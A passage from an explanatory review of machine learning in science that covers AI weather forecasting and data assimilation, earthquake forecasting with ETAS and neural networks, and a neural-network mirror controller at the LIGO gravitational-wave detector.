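Even the largest losses of data reduced AIFS's skill at day five by only about six hours, so it stayed ahead of the IFS. The remaining observations partly made up for the missing ones. Balloons and microwave instruments both provide information about temperature, for example, so losing both could reduce skill by more than the sum of the two separate reductions. AIFS had also trained on analyses made with all these observations, and the experiment did not undo that training.

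### Why AIFS lost more

Bormann and colleagues offer two reasons. One is that AIFS makes smaller errors of its own, so errors in the starting analysis account for more of the total. Suppose starting errors contribute 6 units to the forecast error and the model contributes 8. If the two are independent, the total is √(6² + 8²), or 10. If missing observations raise the starting contribution to 7, the total rises 6%, to 10.6. With a better model that contributes only 5 units, the same change raises the total 10%, from 7.8 to 8.6. The better model is still more accurate, but its error grows more in percentage terms. If this explanation is right, improving the model makes good observations more valuable.

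The other reason is that neural networks can do badly when their input differs from their training data. Removing conventional observations lowered average sea-level pressure in the analyses by up to two hectopascals at high latitudes, and lowered temperatures by more than 0.4 °C in parts of the lower tropical atmosphere. AIFS had not trained on analyses with these biases. Similarly, when ECMWF upgraded the IFS, AIFS at first performed significantly worse with the new analyses, even though they were more accurate, and needed extra training on them.

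Seo and colleagues found the same effect in other AI models. Forecasts started from US operational analyses generally had larger errors than forecasts started from ERA5. They then adjusted the US analyses until each model's short forecasts agreed better with observations, which removed much of the difference. However, they scored all the forecasts against ERA5, which favours forecasts that start from it, and their adjustments used observations from up to six hours after the analysis time.

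Bormann and colleagues think the mismatch with training data may well be the larger cause. They suggest testing this by training AIFS further on analyses made without each type of observation in turn. Any skill that returned would have been lost because of the mismatch, which is a problem of analysis. Any loss that remained would more likely reflect missing information.

### Forecasting directly from observations

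ECMWF is also developing AI systems that work without a conventional analysis. One, GraphDOP, takes 12 hours of observations and predicts what the instruments will record over the next 12. Its encoder links each observation to the nearest of 40,320 points on a global grid and summarises the data at each point as 1,024 numbers. Training determines what these numbers represent, and they don't correspond to named quantities such as temperature. A processor then moves them forward in time, and a decoder converts them into predicted readings at any chosen place. The training data include thermometer and balloon readings, so GraphDOP can forecast ordinary weather as well as satellite signals.

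In *AI-DOP*, Boucher, Alexe and colleagues compared a newer version of GraphDOP with the IFS at the same resolution for June 2022. In the northern extratropics, GraphDOP's typical error for air temperature near the ground began at 1.8 °C, compared with 2.4 °C for the IFS, and remained smaller until day four. Its forecasts of wind near the ground were better for all ten days. Higher in the atmosphere, the two were about equally accurate for the first 24 to 36 hours, after which the IFS was better. GraphDOP's errors were larger in winter. Some of its advantage near the ground probably arose because it was trained to predict station readings, whereas the IFS calculates averages for much larger areas.

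Systems like this may also depend more on each instrument. Bormann and colleagues report that when researchers withheld observations from a very early version of ECMWF's direct system, forecasts worsened by up to a hundred times as much as in the IFS. Training with more missing data might help. The original GraphDOP was already trained with a random quarter of satellite observations and half of conventional ones removed, but random gaps differ from the loss of a whole type of instrument.

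Another ECMWF system, AIFS-DOP, learns from observations and can reconstruct past weather. Meteorological Technology International's *Machine learning opens new possibilities for global atmospheric reanalysis* reports that it produced a reanalysis for 1981 to 2022 in one working day. The reanalysis reproduced storm tracks and El Niño, and its upper-level wind errors were close to those of ERA5 at the same resolution. But its grid cells were about 112 kilometres wide, it underestimated the strength of hurricanes, and it made dry regions too humid. ECMWF still expects ERA5 and ERA6 to remain the standard records for research and AI training.

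A Microsoft-led team has gone furthest in removing physics models. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (Zhao, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes ObsCast, which forecasts the next 18 hours of weather over land in the United States and Europe on a grid of about five kilometres. One network learns to fill in this grid from stations, satellites and radar. A second network trains on the resulting maps, which in effect replace a physics-based reanalysis, and makes the forecasts.

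Zhao and colleagues tested ObsCast on about 800 American stations that they had kept out of its training. It generally beat the operational physics-based models at forecasting temperature, humidity and wind near the ground, although America's high-resolution model did better on temperature after about 14 hours. ObsCast's lead in rain forecasts lasted only four to eight hours. Its errors also grew along the Canadian border, probably because it has limited information about weather arriving from outside its area.

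FuXiWeather2, developed in Shanghai, covers the whole globe and makes its own analyses from observations. Xu, Sun and colleagues report in *FuXiWeather2* (2026) that its forecasts beat those of ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based system on 91% of the measures tested. It runs without a physics model, but it was trained on ERA5 as well as on observations.

| System | Trained on | Starts a forecast from |
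|---|---|---|
| AIFS 1.1 | ERA5 and operational analyses | IFS analyses |
| FuXiWeather2 | ERA5 and observations | observations and its own earlier forecast |
| GraphDOP | observations, some checked against ERA5 | observations |
| ObsCast | observations | observations |

A forecasting system is therefore easier to run without a physics model than to train without one. Even GraphDOP's developers used ERA5 to discard suspicious readings from some conventional instruments, though they expect to be able to drop this step. ObsCast avoids both the physics model and its reanalysis, but so far only for short forecasts over land with many weather stations. Most of the ocean has few surface readings to train it on.

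### How far ahead better data could reach

The value of better starting data depends on how errors grow. If errors always double in T days, making the starting error k times smaller gains

T × log₂(k) days

If forecast errors always doubled every two days, each halving of the starting error would extend the forecast by two days, without limit. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that this does not hold for the atmosphere. Errors in small features grow fastest and then spread to larger ones, so each halving gains less time than the last. If the first gained two days, the second one day, the third half a day, and so on, the total could never exceed four days. This is the strict meaning of the *butterfly effect* and the main reason meteorologists usually put the limit for forecasting day-to-day weather at about two weeks.

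Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged that limit using Google DeepMind's model GraphCast. They started a forecast from ERA5, compared it with the weather that followed, calculated how to change the starting state to make the forecast more accurate, and repeated these steps many times. Across 732 starting times in 2020, this cut the average squared error at ten days by 86%, and so the typical error by a little over 60%. They optimised 61 of these cases over 32 days, and the forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns remained useful for 27.5 days.

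The method requires data on the weather being predicted, so forecasters cannot use it in real time. It is also unclear whether the changes fixed errors in ERA5 or compensated for faults in GraphCast. To check, Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to Huawei's Pangu-Weather model. At day four, its squared error fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted data, which explains some of the difference, but the result suggests that many of the changes were specific to GraphCast.

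Their later paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), strengthens this doubt. They left the starting state unchanged and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit each ten-day period. On 36 dates in 2017, this reduced squared error by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting state. Adjusting the model separately for each day reduced it by 87%. Adjustments this flexible may fit one run of weather without correcting a real fault in the model, and Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that this makes their interpretation of the 30-day result less certain.

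They also tried accepting a change to the starting state only if it improved both models' forecasts. These changes reduced the typical error in large-scale pressure patterns by 31% in GraphCast and 21% in Pangu-Weather. These reductions may be a better guide to what improved starting data could achieve, although both models were trained on ERA5 and could share some of its errors.

In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) report that small starting errors in the AI models they tested generally grew at the same rate however small they were, so the butterfly effect was missing. They attribute this to training data that leave out fast, small-scale motions. When they ran Pangu-Weather in one-hour steps instead of 24-hour steps, tiny errors grew much faster, as in physics-based models, but its forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days instead of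 9.3. They also trained a network to predict the weather backwards in time, and it remained skilful for 6.5 days into the past. Physics-based models fail at this almost immediately, because friction and mixing erase the details needed to reconstruct earlier weather.

If an AI model lacks the process thought to limit forecasts, its behaviour is weak evidence about where the limit lies. Vonich and Hakim respond that their forecasts matched the real atmosphere, so small-scale errors may have only a weak effect on large weather patterns. But this argument holds only if the long forecasts were not just the result of overfitting, and their later results leave that uncertain.

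Vonich and Hakim cite a more cautious estimate from physics-based models, in which cutting starting errors to a tenth of today's would extend useful mid-latitude forecasts to about 15 days. By the square-root rule, reducing the errors that much by averaging alone would take a hundred times as many independent observations.

### A new radar for clouds

New kinds of measurement may help more than more of the existing kinds. EarthCARE, a European and Japanese satellite selected by the European Space Agency in 2004 and launched in May 2024, carries a radar that measures the inside of clouds. The radar sends out pulses with a wavelength of about three millimetres and times the echoes from droplets and ice at different heights. It also measures how fast these particles are rising or falling, which no earlier radar in space could do.

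The echoes are difficult to convert into an amount of water. For small droplets, the strength of the echo grows with the sixth power of their diameter, so one droplet returns the same echo as 64 droplets half as wide. A little drizzle can therefore hide the signal from the rest of the cloud. Data assimilation avoids the conversion by calculating the echo the model's cloud would produce and comparing it with the measurement. Mark Fielding and Marta Janisková of ECMWF developed this method using an older American radar, CloudSat, and in 2020 reported modest improvements in forecasts. ECMWF therefore had a way to use such data years before EarthCARE launched.

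A system that learns only from observations would need a long enough record from the instrument, or from a similar one. GraphDOP trained on 18 years of data, while EarthCARE's planned mission is three years. Xu and colleagues had too short a record for some newer satellite data, so they used physics models to simulate what the instruments would have recorded before June 2023.

EarthCARE's radar also measures only a strip about 800 metres wide, which covers roughly 500,000 square kilometres a day, or 0.1% of the Earth's surface. Data assimilation can use the measurements to correct the analysis nearby, but most clouds will form and disappear without the radar passing over them. AIFS 1.1, which ECMWF has since replaced with AIFS 2, does not represent cloud water at each height, so the radar could improve its forecasts only indirectly, through better temperatures, humidity and winds in the starting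 analysis.

AIFS gained its extra skill from observations that ECMWF already had, but each new forecast still depends on recent observations. Seo and colleagues tested this with Microsoft's Aurora model. They started it from the average weather for the time of year, which contains no information about that day's weather, and the forecasts had large errors. Adjusting the starting state to fit real observations made the forecasts much more accurate, though still less accurate than those started from ERA5.

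## Earthquake forecasting with larger catalogues and neural networks

Seismologists cannot directly measure the forces on a fault ten kilometres underground, and a fault may go more than a century between large earthquakes, so they have few chances to test forecasts of them. Weather forecasters, by contrast, can measure the atmosphere at every height and check a new forecast every day. Seismologists do have records of many small earthquakes, and machine learning has recently found many more in the same kind of data. If small earthquakes carry information about larger ones, better analysis of these records could improve forecasts without new instruments.

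An earthquake *prediction* gives the time, place and size of a particular earthquake, while a *forecast* gives a probability, such as a 10% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more in a certain region within a week. Beroza, Segou and Mousavi (2021), in *Machine learning and earthquake forecasting*, write that short-term prediction "remains elusive and is perhaps impossible". Forecasting is more successful, mainly because earthquakes cluster.

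### How ETAS works

The standard forecasting model is ETAS, short for Epidemic-Type Aftershock Sequence. Government agencies in California, New Zealand, Italy, Japan and Switzerland have adopted it, according to Stockman, Lawson and Werner (2024), in *EarthquakeNPP*. In ETAS, each earthquake raises the chance of others nearby, and those can trigger more in turn, much as an infection spreads. Leaving out location, the expected number of earthquakes per day at time t is

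rate(t) = μ + Σ k e^(a(mᵢ − M₀)) / (t − tᵢ + c)^p

Here μ is a steady background rate, and the sum adds a contribution from every past earthquake, where mᵢ is the earthquake's magnitude and tᵢ is when it occurred. M₀ is the smallest magnitude included. Seismologists fit k, a, c and p to past data. Since p is usually close to 1, an earthquake's contribution after ten days is about a tenth of what it was after one day. If a is 2.3, an earthquake one magnitude unit larger triggers ten times as many others. In the full model, each contribution also falls with distance.

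ETAS takes magnitudes from the Gutenberg–Richter law, under which earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each extra unit of magnitude. If the expected number of earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more next week is 100, the expected number of magnitude 6 or more is 0.1, which means roughly a 10% chance of at least one.

The same law explains why small earthquakes might matter. There are about ten times as many earthquakes around magnitude 2 as around magnitude 3. If each magnitude 2 earthquake triggers a tenth as many others as a magnitude 3 does, the two groups trigger about the same number in total. A catalogue that leaves out the magnitude 2 earthquakes would then miss much of the triggering.

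### Scoring a forecast

Seismologists compare two forecasts by their *information gain per earthquake*. For each earthquake that happened, they divide the rate one model gave for that time and place by the rate the other gave, and take the natural logarithm. They then average these logarithms and correct for any difference in the total number of earthquakes the models forecast.

Suppose ten earthquakes occur in 100 days. One model gives a constant rate of 0.1 a day. The other gives 0.5 a day for the ten days after a large earthquake and 0.056 a day for the remaining ninety, so both forecast ten in total. If eight of the ten earthquakes fall in the active period, the second model's information gain is

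(8 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 2 × ln(0.056/0.1)) / 10 ≈ 1.2

The rate it gave when earthquakes happened was therefore typically about 3.2 times as high (e^1.17). If all ten had fallen in the quiet period, its gain would have been about −0.6, so the score penalises confident mistakes.

### Finding the small earthquakes

Analysts used to build earthquake catalogues by looking for the arrival of P and S waves in recordings from each station. Neural networks trained on decades of this work can now find arrivals much faster, including fainter ones. Other software then groups arrivals from different stations that fit a single source and calculates where and when the earthquake happened. The resulting catalogues typically contain at least ten times as many earthquakes as the earlier ones, according to Beroza and colleagues.

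Another method, *template matching*, searches old recordings for faint signals that resemble those of known earthquakes. It works because earthquakes on the same patch of fault produce similar waves. Researchers used it on ten years of recordings from southern California and found about 1.8 million earthquakes.

A series of earthquakes that began near Amatrice, in central Italy, in August 2016 killed about 300 people. Italy's real-time catalogue lists 73,009 earthquakes over roughly the next year, while one made with a neural network lists 900,058. Software accounts for only part of the difference, because the larger catalogue also used data from temporary seismometers that researchers set up after the first large earthquake.

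In 2022 seismologists from Britain, Italy and the United States tested whether catalogues like this one improved forecasts. They forecast earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more during the Italian sequence, using the real-time catalogue and three larger ones. They ran both ETAS and a physics-based model. The physics-based model calculates how each earthquake changes the stress on surrounding faults and uses friction laws from laboratory experiments to estimate how many more earthquakes will follow.

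The larger catalogues did not clearly improve the forecasts. In the physics-based model, none of them did better than the real-time catalogue. In ETAS, they did better when the team scored the forecasts against one of the larger catalogues, but slightly worse when it scored them against another. Small earthquakes seem to contain useful information, because forecasts from each larger catalogue generally improved as the team included earthquakes down to about magnitude 2. Going down to magnitude 1 helped little and sometimes made the forecasts worse.

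One reason may be that the forecast map was too coarse. It used squares two kilometres wide, but a magnitude 2 earthquake breaks a patch of fault only about 50 metres across. With five-kilometre squares, ETAS was clearly better than the physics-based model at forecasting locations. Its lead halved with two-kilometre squares and almost disappeared with 500-metre ones. The physics-based model had therefore calculated useful detail that the coarser maps hid.

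The catalogues also disagreed about bigger earthquakes. Over the same six months, the real-time catalogue listed 1,088 of magnitude 3 or more, while one of the larger catalogues listed only 809. Estimates of where one magnitude 5.4 earthquake began differed by about four kilometres, or two squares on the map. Magnitude errors also affect the forecasts. If a is 2.3, overestimating an earthquake's magnitude by 0.3 doubles the number of earthquakes that ETAS forecasts it will trigger.

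### A forecast in seconds

A neural network might find patterns in these catalogues that ETAS cannot represent. In *Towards a deep learning approach for short-term data-driven spatiotemporal seismicity rate forecasting*, Dervisi, Segou and colleagues (2025) trained two networks to map the number of earthquakes expected on the day after one of magnitude 4 or more. Each network received a week of maps showing the number of earthquakes, their largest magnitude and their average depth in squares about ten kilometres wide.

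The team compared the networks with ETAS in southern California and Italy, and with a forecast that repeated the previous day's map. The location score below is 1 if a forecast marks every square that had an earthquake and no others.

| Forecast | Location score | Average error per square |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller network (4 million parameters) | 0.68 | 1.68 earthquakes |
| Larger network (107 million parameters) | 0.68 | 0.81 earthquakes |
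| ETAS | 0.64 | 0.73 earthquakes |
| Previous day's map | 0.65 | 0.85 earthquakes |

The networks were slightly better at forecasting where earthquakes would occur, and ETAS was slightly better at forecasting how many. None of them was much better than the previous day's map. ETAS may have been at a disadvantage, because the team refitted it for each forecast using a week of data that lacked many small earthquakes.

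The networks' clear advantage was speed. Once trained, they produced a forecast in seconds, while ETAS took from a few minutes to several hours, or days when there were many earthquakes to simulate. This speed could be useful in the first hours after a large earthquake. However, the total number of earthquakes fell outside the expected range for about 70% of the networks' forecasts and more than 80% of ETAS's, whereas a well-calibrated model would miss about 5% of the time. The test is too strict for aftershocks because it treats earthquakes as independent, but that probably doesn't explain failure rates this high.

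Dervisi and colleagues also found that training on more detailed catalogues raised the smaller network's location score on detailed catalogues from 0.72 to 0.79, but lowered its score on mostly standard ones from 0.72 to 0.41. Researchers do not yet have a long record of consistent quality, because long catalogues tend to omit small earthquakes and the detailed ones cover short periods.

### Five neural networks against ETAS

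Computer scientists had already reported good results from neural networks that forecast earthquakes, but they had often used weak tests. Stockman and colleagues criticise a widely used test based on Japanese data for leaving out November 2010 to December 2011. That period includes the magnitude 9 Tohoku earthquake, the largest ever recorded in Japan, and many of its aftershocks. The test also alternated training and testing periods, so a network could train on an earthquake's aftershocks and then be tested on the days just before them.

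Dervisi's team showed that a network's score can depend heavily on how the earthquake catalogue is split between training and testing. When they trained a network on older earthquakes in New Zealand and tested it on newer ones, its location score was 0.55. When they split the same catalogue at random, the score was 0.95. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different earthquakes, but the first test is closer to real forecasting because a forecaster has no data from the future.

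*EarthquakeNPP* provides a stricter test. It uses several catalogues from California, covering 1971 to 2021, and keeps the training, validation and test periods in time order. The state-wide catalogue's test period runs from 2007 to early 2020 and contains 23,059 earthquakes. Some of the other catalogues include much smaller earthquakes, down to magnitude 0.6 in one case.

Stockman and colleagues tested five neural networks, and none outperformed ETAS overall. Three of the networks forecast an earthquake rate for each time and place, so the team could score them much as in the example above. Their timing forecasts were often about as good as those from ETAS and occasionally slightly better, but ETAS forecast locations better than all three in every catalogue.

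The other two networks generate simulated earthquakes, so the team simulated each test day 10,000 times with each network and with ETAS. The observed number of earthquakes was consistent with the ETAS simulations on 88–96% of days, depending on the catalogue. For one network the range was 69–86%. For the other it was 86–88% in three catalogues, but 27% in a fourth and 0.5% in the fifth.

The networks were weakest after large earthquakes, when forecasts matter most. They did not use the magnitudes of past earthquakes, so a magnitude 7 had no more influence on the forecast than a magnitude 3. Some also used only the last 20 earthquakes, which can all happen within minutes during a busy sequence, while ETAS uses the whole catalogue. But after a magnitude 7.2 earthquake near the Mexican border in 2010, ETAS and both simulation networks forecast too few aftershocks at first.

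In quieter periods the networks sometimes did better than ETAS, which assumes a constant background rate. They also improved relative to ETAS when the team included smaller earthquakes. These results suggest that the catalogues contain information ETAS does not use. The benchmark is also poor evidence about the limits of neural networks in general, because these five lacked an input that seismologists have known for decades to be important.

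### Combining ETAS with a network

In *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a hybrid model whose neural network receives the times and magnitudes of the last 20 earthquakes and, unlike the earlier networks, ETAS's estimate of how many earthquakes to expect. The network can therefore learn when to depart from ETAS instead of relearning what ETAS already contains.

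The team always scored forecasts on earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more, but varied how many smaller ones the model could use. In the Italian sequence, the hybrid model predicted timing better than ETAS when it could use earthquakes down to about magnitude 1.2. It scored better than ETAS on 55% to 58% of the target earthquakes in each of three test periods. Its advantage shrank as the team removed small earthquakes, and ETAS was as good or better in several tests without earthquakes below about magnitude 2.3. The hybrid model had the best average timing score in all five *EarthquakeNPP* catalogues.

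This is better evidence that small earthquakes can improve forecasts, although the gain is modest. Xiong and colleagues tested the model on past earthquakes and did not forecast locations. In their main comparisons, the hybrid also used many small earthquakes, while ETAS used only those of magnitude 3 or more. They limited ETAS to larger earthquakes because it needs a complete catalogue to work reliably, but the hybrid therefore had more data as well as a different method.

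The hybrid did not consistently improve magnitude forecasts, and the simple Gutenberg–Richter law was best in five of six comparisons. The hybrid can therefore help estimate when the next earthquake of magnitude 3 or more will happen, but not whether it will be a 3 or a 7. A higher rate of earthquakes still makes a large one more likely. If the expected number of earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more next week rose from 100 to 200, the chance of one of magnitude 6 or more would rise from about 10% to 18%.

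Some researchers think magnitudes may be partly forecastable. Beroza and colleagues cite work that uses changes in the ratio of small to large earthquakes during a sequence to judge whether a larger one is likely. In Xiong's study, the network did not find a reliable signal of that kind in the catalogues it used, but the results don't rule out partial forecasting.

### The aftershock map

*Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes* (DeVries, Viégas and colleagues, 2018) reported that a neural network could forecast aftershock locations much better than a standard measure of stress. The researchers divided the area around each large earthquake into cells and calculated how the earthquake had changed the stress in each one. The network then used 12 numbers describing this change to estimate whether each cell would have an aftershock.

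The team measured accuracy by the chance that a cell with an aftershock gets a higher score than a cell without one. Guessing gives 0.5. The network reached 0.85 and the standard stress measure reached 0.58.

Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, got the same 0.85 from a model with two adjustable parameters, compared with the network's 13,451. Their model used a single number for each cell, the sum of the sizes of the stress changes. They then replaced stress with two simpler quantities, the distance r from the fault rupture and the average slip d on the fault, both in metres:

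score = 1 / (1 + e^−(10.18 − 2.32 log₁₀ r + 1.16 log₁₀ d))

This model scored 0.86. With one metre of slip, it gives a cell ten kilometres away a score of 0.71 and a cell 100 kilometres away a score of 0.19. In other words, aftershocks tend to happen close to the fault that broke, especially if it slipped a long way, as seismologists already knew. The cell scores are not true probabilities, because the training data contained equal numbers of cells with and without aftershocks. Only 5.4% of the test cells that scored above 0.5 had an aftershock, the same percentage as for the neural network.

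Brendan Meade, senior author on the 2018 paper, published a reply in *Nature*, as Mignan (2019) notes in *Forecasting aftershocks*. Meade, DeVries and others had already ranked simple measures of stress in 2017 and obtained about the same accuracy as the network. This weakens one defence of the network, that it helped show which measures matter, which is based on the 2018 paper's finding that a few simple ones explained most of the network's forecasts. The network may have been a reasonable way to search for a pattern, but it did not forecast aftershocks better than simple formulas.

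*Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (2026) reports a similar result for Central Asia. A neural network's lead over a simple linear model disappeared once the linear model had a separate baseline for each map cell.

### A possible signal two hours before

In July 2023 Quentin Bletery and Jean-Mathieu Nocquet reported in *Science* that faults may begin to slip slowly about two hours before a large earthquake. They collected 3,026 GPS records from the day before 90 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more. For each station, they worked out which way the ground would move if the fault had already been slipping where the earthquake later started. They then added up how far the stations had moved in those directions. The total rose faster and faster during the last two hours, although the movement was too small to detect before any single earthquake.

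Kyle Bradley and Judith Hubbard repeated the analysis after removing errors that neighbouring GPS stations share, and the signal disappeared. Such errors can come from small mistakes in the satellites' estimated positions, and adding up more records doesn't reliably cancel them. Bletery and Nocquet replied that this correction could remove a real signal, because a slipping fault would move neighbouring stations together too.

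Researchers could settle the dispute by fixing the method and then applying it only to later earthquakes. About fifteen earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more happen each year, so collecting another 90 would take about six years. Even if the signal is real, using it for warnings would require much more precise GPS or a much denser network of stations. Authorities would also need to know how often faults slip in this way without a large earthquake following.

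### Why large earthquakes remain hard to forecast

Seismologists may be missing the most important measurement, the stress on the fault. Large earthquakes often start around ten kilometres down, and very few boreholes get near that depth. Researchers instead calculate changes in stress from movements at the surface and assumptions about the rock. Laboratory experiments suggest that better access could help. Beroza and colleagues describe some in which machine learning used faint vibrations that researchers had taken for noise to estimate when a small artificial fault would fail. But laboratory faults are far simpler than real ones, and the instruments are right beside them.

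If missing stress measurements are the main problem, forecasts should improve most on faults with instruments close by, even without more large earthquakes to learn from. An early attempt near Parkfield, California, was discouraging. In the 1980s American seismologists expected a magnitude 6 earthquake there by 1993 and surrounded the fault with instruments. The earthquake came in 2004, and the instruments recorded no clear warning. However, most of them were at or near the surface, so they could have missed a small signal at depth.

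Machine learning cannot fix the shortage of large earthquakes by searching old recordings, because catalogues already include the large ones. The southern California catalogue of 1.8 million earthquakes has only 303 shallow ones of magnitude 4 or more. Earthquakes usually become about ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude, so a sample of that size would contain an average of 0.3 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more. Researchers can combine data from many regions, but this assumes that faults in different places, such as Chile and California, behave alike.

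Researchers could test how much the short record matters by training the same model on five, ten, twenty and forty years of data and evaluating each version on the same later earthquakes. If forecasts of large earthquakes were still improving at forty years, a longer record would probably help. If they had stopped improving much earlier, the model would more likely need a different kind of measurement.

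Earthquake size may also be impossible to forecast much better than the Gutenberg–Richter law does. Large earthquakes may begin exactly like small ones and keep growing only if the next patch of fault happens to be close to breaking. The hybrid model's failure to improve on magnitude fits this idea, but the model would also be expected to fail if the necessary information were in the stress and not in the catalogue. Simulations could help separate these possibilities, because researchers know the stress everywhere on a simulated fault and could rerun the simulation after changing it very slightly. If tiny changes often turned a magnitude 4 into a magnitude 7, useful forecasts of size would require impossibly precise measurements. The result would apply to real faults only if the simulation represented them well.

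All three explanations could be partly true, but only the shortage of large earthquakes is certain, and it makes the other two harder to test. Suppose a new method raises alarms that cover 5% of the time in each region. If the alarms were no better than chance, they would catch three or more of the next ten large earthquakes only about 1% of the time, so ten earthquakes could provide good evidence that the method works. Waiting for ten would take less than a year worldwide, but about five hundred years in a region that has one every fifty years.

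## Machine learning inside instruments: gravitational-wave detectors and space telescopes

Gravitational-wave astronomers can record more events each year by making their detectors more sensitive, whereas seismologists have to wait for large earthquakes. Gravitational waves are ripples in space that spread out from violent events such as the merger of two black holes. The American observatory LIGO first detected them in 2015. By May 2026, LIGO and its partners in Italy and Japan had confirmed 390 detections.

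### How LIGO works, and how it disturbs itself

LIGO has two detectors, in Louisiana and Washington State, each shaped like an L with arms four kilometres long. A laser beam splits in two at the corner, and each half bounces back and forth between mirrors in one arm before the two recombine. Engineers adjust the arms so that the returning light waves almost cancel out. A passing gravitational wave makes one arm slightly longer than the other, which changes how much the waves cancel and so how bright the combined light is. LIGO can measure a change in length of about 10⁻¹⁹ metres, or a ten-thousandth of the width of a proton.

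Tides and ground vibrations are about ten trillion times larger than that. Each 40-kilogram mirror hangs from a chain of pendulums, which blocks most shaking faster than about 10 hertz (ten cycles a second). Slower shaking still gets through, much of it from ocean waves, and the laser light pushes on the mirrors hard enough to make their tilt unstable. Controllers therefore measure the mirrors' angles and apply forces to correct them.

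The sensors measure slow movements well, but between 10 and 30 hertz their own noise is far larger than the mirrors' real movement. The controller responds to this noise too, which shakes the mirrors. LIGO scientist Christopher Wipf compares the effect to the faint hiss of noise-cancelling headphones in a quiet room (LIGO, 2025). Pushing the mirrors harder suppresses more of the slow shaking but adds more shaking between 10 and 30 hertz.

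A tilting mirror changes the measured length of the arm by

ΔL = y × θ

where y is the distance from the laser spot to the mirror's axis of rotation and θ is the tilt in radians. If the spot is one millimetre off, a tilt of only 10⁻¹⁶ radians changes the length by 10⁻¹⁹ metres. The spot also wanders slowly, so the error is the product of two changing quantities, which makes it hard to subtract from the data afterwards.

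### Deep Loop Shaping

In *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping*, Buchli, Tracey and colleagues (2025) replaced one of these controllers with a neural network. They chose the control loop hardest to stabilise, which handles one kind of up-and-down tilt shared by the mirrors in both arms.

They first measured how the mirrors respond to a push and built a simulation from the results. They then trained the network on about 50 simulated copies at once by *reinforcement learning*, in which software tries different actions and learns to prefer those that earn a higher reward. Each run lasted 1,024 simulated seconds. The team varied the strength of the ground noise and shifted the frequency of the unstable tilt by up to 20%, so that the network would not depend on one version of LIGO.

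The reward combined measurements at different frequencies. One filter measured slow errors in the mirrors' angle, others measured how hard the network was pushing between 8 and 30 hertz, and another checked for unwanted pushing at higher frequencies. The software turned each measurement into a score between 0 and 1, then multiplied the scores to get the reward. Three scores of 0.9 give a reward of 0.73, but if one falls to 0.1, the reward drops to 0.08. The network therefore could not make up for a wobbling mirror by pushing very little at 8 hertz and above.

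After training, the team stopped updating the network and installed it at the Livingston detector in Louisiana. It chose a new push 256 times a second, using the last second of readings. An early version ran in April and August 2024, and in the August trial it reduced the controller's output between 10 and 30 hertz about fourfold. A redesigned network ran for more than ten minutes on 5 December and reduced the output in that band more than 30-fold, and up to 100-fold in parts of it. This put the control loop's noise well below the disturbance from the laser's photons striking the mirrors at random.

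The method reduced noise from one control loop by 30 to 100 times in one range of frequencies. LIGO's news release describes this too broadly, as a reduction in the mirrors' motion. The slow error in the mirrors' angle was about three times larger with the network than with the usual controller, though still well within the design limit. This was a better compromise, because the extra slow error was harmless and the noise was much lower.

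A conventional method might achieve something similar. Buchli and colleagues also calculated optimised linear controllers, which performed about as well in simulation but reacted too violently to sudden disturbances. *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (MacMillan and McCuller, 2026) addresses this weakness in a different control loop at the Washington detector. Its method calculates the best controller directly, with a chosen safety margin and no training. It also calculates the lowest noise a linear controller can reach, so engineers know when adjusting one further by hand won't help.

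The network has no mathematical guarantee of stability, so the team tested it in simulation against sudden jolts and ground noise up to ten times the normal level. The network's output varied more over time than the usual controller's. These variations were weak, but similar ones could cause false alarms in a more sensitive detector. The trials totaled well over an hour, which is short for an observatory that runs for months at a time. In the abstract of a later talk, *Improving mirror stabilization control of a gravitational wave observatory*, Buchli describes the same demonstration and mentions no routine use.

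### From less noise to more events

How much removing one source of noise helps depends on how much noise remains. Suppose one loop contributes 3 units of noise at some frequency and everything else contributes 4. If the two are independent, the total is √(3² + 4²), or 5. Removing the loop's noise completely leaves 4, a reduction of only 20%.

A detector's *range* is the average distance at which it can detect a standard event, usually the merger of two neutron stars. If such events are evenly spread through space, the number within range grows with the volume:

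events per year ∝ range³

Increasing a detector's range by 10% multiplies the volume it can survey by 1.1³, or 1.33, so it detects about 33% more events. LIGO benefits unusually from lower noise because it measures the height of a wave, which is inversely proportional to distance. Halving the noise at every frequency would double its range and multiply the volume by eight. A telescope measures the energy of light, which falls with the square of distance, so detecting sources that appear half as bright extends its range by only 41% and multiplies the volume by 2.8.

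LIGO (2026) gives a detection range of 150–170 megaparsecs for the observing run that ended in November 2025, and 240–325 for the next long one. (A megaparsec is 3.26 million light years.) Increasing the range from 160 to 240 megaparsecs would let the detectors observe about 3.4 times as many neutron-star mergers. Most of that improvement would come from new hardware, including better mirror coatings and vibration isolation.

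Tracey and Buchli (2025), in *Using AI to perceive the universe in greater depth*, write that using Deep Loop Shaping on all the mirror loops could help astronomers detect hundreds more events a year. Nobody has measured an increase in detections from the method. When they wrote, LIGO was detecting about one black-hole merger every three days, or about 120 a year. To detect 200 more a year, it would have to survey 2.7 times the volume, which requires a range about 39% greater.

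The actual gain would depend on the type of event. Heavy black holes merge at low frequencies, so their detection would improve most with less noise between 10 and 30 hertz. Buchli and colleagues expect that detecting merging neutron stars earlier could double the warning time for telescopes. The cubic rule is also less accurate for the most distant mergers, because the universe has expanded since they happened and the merger rate has changed over time.

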